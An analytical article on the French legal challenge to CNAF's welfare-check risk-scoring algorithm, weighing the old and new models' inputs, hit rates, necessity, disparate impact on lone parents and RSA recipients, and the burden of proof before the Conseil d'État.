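The judges in the SyRI case could not find out what the Dutch model was. With CNAF's new model, anyone can confirm that nationality, sex and address are not inputs and that the model does not modify itself. Lone parenthood is not an input either. The new model gives a person living alone a factor of 1, whereas CNAF's 2014 version multiplied the odds by 1.85 after a recent separation, divorce or bereavement.

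Publication also turned one factual dispute into a purely legal one, which the judges can decide without further technical evidence. French law protects people against discrimination based on family situation and on vulnerability caused by their economic situation. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, which the claimants' lawyer filed in January 2026, lists the factors that raise scores on those grounds, including RSA (up to 1.8), a partner without work (1.3) and a child over 19 (1.5, or 2.1 in model 2). CNAF answers that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The claimants reply that using a fact to calculate a benefit treats nobody worse, but using it to decide whom to check treats some people worse.

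CNAF's publications do not include the model it was using when it refused the claimants' request. CNAF built that model in 2018 and used it until January 2026. It had declined to release the code, and France's commission on access to documents agreed with the refusal because the scoring could uncover fraud. The claimants had to work from the 2010 and 2014 versions. La Quadrature du Net asked for the 2018 model again on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when its lawyer filed two days later.

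In *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), CNAF presented the new model as a way to combine effective checks with transparency. Five days after publishing the code, it filed a defence that still argued for keeping the old version secret. Fear of fraud is a weak reason to hide a model that no longer selects anyone, especially once CNAF has published every factor in the replacement.

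### Aim and suitability

The parties disagree about what the scoring is for. In *Mémoire en réplique*, the claimants' reply of December 2025, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh writes that CNAF told the court it was fighting fraud. But CNAF's technical note says that nearly all its checks look for mistakes in declarations, and that 7% of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 led to a finding of fraud. The claimants press the point because fighting benefit fraud has constitutional status in France and, they argue, recovering overpayments does not.

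A court would probably accept either aim as legitimate. In the passage quoted from her observations, the Défenseure des droits, France's independent rights ombudsman, describes sound management of public money and the fight against fraud as legitimate objectives, although the claimants' lawyer contends that she found no legitimate aim. She objected that CNAF had not shown its means to be necessary and appropriate.

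The comparator for suitability is random selection, which finds a large, lasting overpayment in 18% of files. CNAF has not published a hit rate for the new score, or any result on files that it kept out of the training data. The score almost certainly beats chance, because 42% of households in the sample with more than €250 a month of in-work benefit were in the target group, and the model gives that entry its highest or second-highest factor. But the possible improvement is limited, since with a base rate of 18% even a perfect model's hit rate would be only 5.6 times that of random selection.

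CNAF's own account is more damaging to the 2018 model. CNAF trained it on data from October 2015 to March 2017, so the newest data were seven and a half years old when CNAF refused to repeal the scoring. The model didn't account for reforms to the in-work benefit in 2019 or to housing benefit in 2021. The court therefore has good reason to ask for recent hit rates, though none of this proves that the model had stopped working.

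The new model has a similar weakness in the factor of 2.9 for corrections. The training files end in March 2023, before anyone received a pre-filled declaration to correct, so CNAF estimated the factor by comparing what people had declared with what employers and benefit bodies had reported. People who declare too little without seeing the employer's figure may differ from people who see it and change it, perhaps because it is wrong. Only random checks on recent files can show whether the factor still holds.

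The claimants argue that the scoring performs poorly compared with CNAF's other checks, and that CNAF must prove otherwise. Their filing cites Article 6(2) of the GDPR for this burden of proof, although the duty to demonstrate compliance is in Article 5(2). The argument is unlikely to succeed on suitability alone, because the standard for suitability is low.

### Necessity

CNAF has about 700 sworn inspectors for home visits, and it concludes in its note that scoring is necessary when staff are scarce. Scarcity is a good reason to choose files carefully, but it does not show that CNAF needs this particular method.

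The published tables allow a rough comparison. Suppose CNAF made 166,000 checks, the number the score prompted in 2024, on households picked at random from one of the following groups.

| Group | Share in the target, from the sample | Large overpayments found | Checks that find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households | 18% | 30,000 | 136,000 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 33% | 55,000 | 111,000 |
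| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 42% | 70,000 | 96,000 |

Limited staff is a good reason to prefer the score to purely random checks, which would find far fewer overpayments for the same effort, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a rule with one input. To justify its other inputs, the score would have to do clearly better than 42%, and nobody outside CNAF can tell whether it does. The 42% comes from about 840 files, so its margin of error is around three points. All these shares should fall as pre-filled declarations prevent mistakes. The one-input rule needs less data, but it would direct every check at low-paid workers, so it is not clearly less restrictive.

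CNAF itself plans a similar comparison, which will measure the score against random selection and against choosing the households with the highest benefits over six months. For each method, it will report the share of files in the target group, the share with any overpayment, and the average and median sums. This is the right evidence, but it will come after the launch. The 12,000 files had known outcomes, so CNAF could have published a first version beforehand.

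Cnaf's own ethics working group warned about this in November 2025. Its members noted that the Council of Europe had been urging states since 2017 to give up such targeting, which meant either choosing people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. They added that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

The claimants propose either random checks or targeting by criteria that staff develop from known patterns of serious fraud. Members of parliament proposed a similar approach in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, which would require random selection unless CNAF had information pointing to fraud, and would forbid selection by family situation, income or type of benefit.

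Checks based on tip-offs can be intrusive in other ways. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), police requests lead to several thousand checks on benefit recipients a year, and an officer's suspicion is enough to start one. Inspectors can also ask the police who owns the cars parked outside a claimant's house. The group has brought a separate case against these exchanges of information. To compare the score with tip-offs, a judge would need to know how the score performs, how many tips are correct and whom they concern.

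Preventing mistakes may be the strongest alternative to the score. CNAF attributes the high factors for the in-work benefit to the complexity of the declaration, and it expects pre-filling to reduce errors considerably. It also expects many existing checks to become obsolete, and plans to move the freed staff to score-based checks and serious fraud. The score could therefore select more people just as the errors it looks for become rarer. Limited staff may be a much weaker justification for the score in 2027, even if it was a sound one in 2024.

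CNAF's redesign may also help the claimants challenge older versions of the model, which used the number of website visits and emails. CNAF defended such inputs in court as directly linked to its purpose, then left them out of the new model. If the new model performs as well as the old ones, CNAF did not need those inputs, but it has published no comparison.

### Balance

The parties disagree about how much the score decides. CNAF stresses that inspectors work from a ranked list but also use other information and plan their home visits to save travel. It gave the court a table showing that 37% of households with scores between 0.9 and 1 had no check in the following 12 months. The claimants pointed to the rest of that table, in which the share checked rises from 28% for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 54%, 60% and 63% in the next three bands.

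The claimants quote minutes of CNAF's ethics working group, which record that inspectors check almost all households with scores in the top 1%. That is about 138,000 households, not far below the 166,000 checks that the score prompted in 2024. The 37% does not necessarily contradict this. CNAF required at least 12 or 18 months between two such checks, so some high scorers may have had no check because an inspector had visited recently. If so, the 37% is poor evidence of independent human judgement. The claimants also object that CNAF pooled local funds with different cut-offs and mixed several kinds of check.

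They argue that the score is itself an automated decision under the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, because inspectors draw strongly on it. Inspectors check nearly all of the highest-scoring households, which supports the argument in those cases. The argument is much less convincing for households scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, because inspectors check fewer than a third of them.

An internal CNAF study from October 2025 shows who these households are. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee, which includes members of two of the claimant organisations (attendance list, CNAF, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes*). The claimants then filed it in court. These are its figures for the 2018 model.

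| Households | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Lone parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Lone mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, a foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

On these rounded figures, lone mothers were about five times as likely as other households to face a score-based check. The claimants' lawyer also says that the same groups are over-represented in the top 5% under the new model, but gives no figures. If so, removing nationality from the inputs did not remove the disparity for foreign nationals.

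CNAF told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant. The claimants replied that the study covers every recipient in 2024, so sampling error cannot explain the gaps. The claimants' argument is stronger. The last two columns also match closely, which suggests that the top 5% is a fair guide to who gets checked.

The study does not show how often the score is wrong about each group. In the random sample, about 32% of households that had received RSA in the past year were in the target group, roughly twice the 15% rate among other households. But RSA recipients' share of the top 5% of scores is nearly four times their share of all households. This doesn't prove that the model treats them unfairly, because selecting only the highest scores can magnify a modest difference in average risk. The court would need the false positive rate and hit rate for each group.

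Neither rate appears in CNAF's monitoring plan. CNAF promises instead to measure how far groups, including those defined by sex, nationality, age and disability, are over- or under-represented among the people checked. But it could calculate error rates with little extra work by also scoring the files it checks at random each year. About 300 of these 6,000 files would fall in the top 5% of scores, enough to estimate the overall hit rate to within about six percentage points. About 960 would belong to lone parents, enough to estimate their false positive rate to within about three points.

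CNAF also argues that every selection method burdens some group. Its score selects more low-income households than wealthy ones, but fewer households with no income at all. Random selection and a highest-benefit rule would both check households with no income more often. This is a weak objection to random selection, since those households would face the same risk of a check as everyone else. It is a fairer objection to the highest-benefit rule. The claimants treat the passage as an admission that the model targets poverty by design.

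Checks vary in severity. CNAF reports that a third of score-based checks in 2024 took place on site and the rest on paper. But it also reports that score-based checks made up 46% of its 91,000 on-site checks, or about 42,000, which would be only a quarter of all score-based checks. The claimants say that most score-based checks are on site, so the court should ask for the actual count. During a home visit, an inspector can examine any document and question the neighbours. The claimants cite an account of inspectors counting toothbrushes to find out whether someone lives alone.

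CNAF told the court that a check only requires people to answer an inspector's questions. The Défenseure des droits disagreed, saying that checks are intrusive, cause anxiety and can stigmatise people. In a study CNAF commissioned, the sociologist Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when the score has selected a household. A household wrongly selected by the score may therefore have a worse experience than one the inspector knows was chosen at random, and counting checks would not capture that difference.

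### Who has to prove it

Because the evidence on errors is missing, the result may depend on the burden of proof. Under France's 2008 discrimination law, a claimant has to present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then justify the measure. CNAF argues that organisations that represent no identified victim cannot use this rule. The claimants rely on several EU rulings that let associations use it. The Défenseure des droits agreed that their evidence raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, and concluded that CNAF had not rebutted it.

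The Conseil d'État can also order CNAF to produce the 2018 code and factors, as the claimants have asked. If an administration ignores such an order, the claimant gets the benefit of the doubt under French case law. Such an order would deal with the missing model more directly than asking experts to infer its behaviour from the 2014 version.

The court could rule differently on the old and new models. The claimants mainly ask it to annul the 2024 refusal. If that fails, they ask it to end the scoring from January 2026 because of the new model. The court would assess the new model on the circumstances at the date of its ruling, so CNAF's promised comparison with random selection could be decisive if it is ready in time.

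The claimants' allies also want a ruling that applies beyond France. In a press release published by the trade union federation Solidaires, which has joined the case, Bastien Le Querrec of La Quadrature du Net calls on the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. One proposed question is whether associations without an identified victim can rely on the shifted burden of proof in social security cases. A referral now would probably take more than a year. By the time the case returned to Paris, model 1 would be out of use and only the 11-input model would remain.
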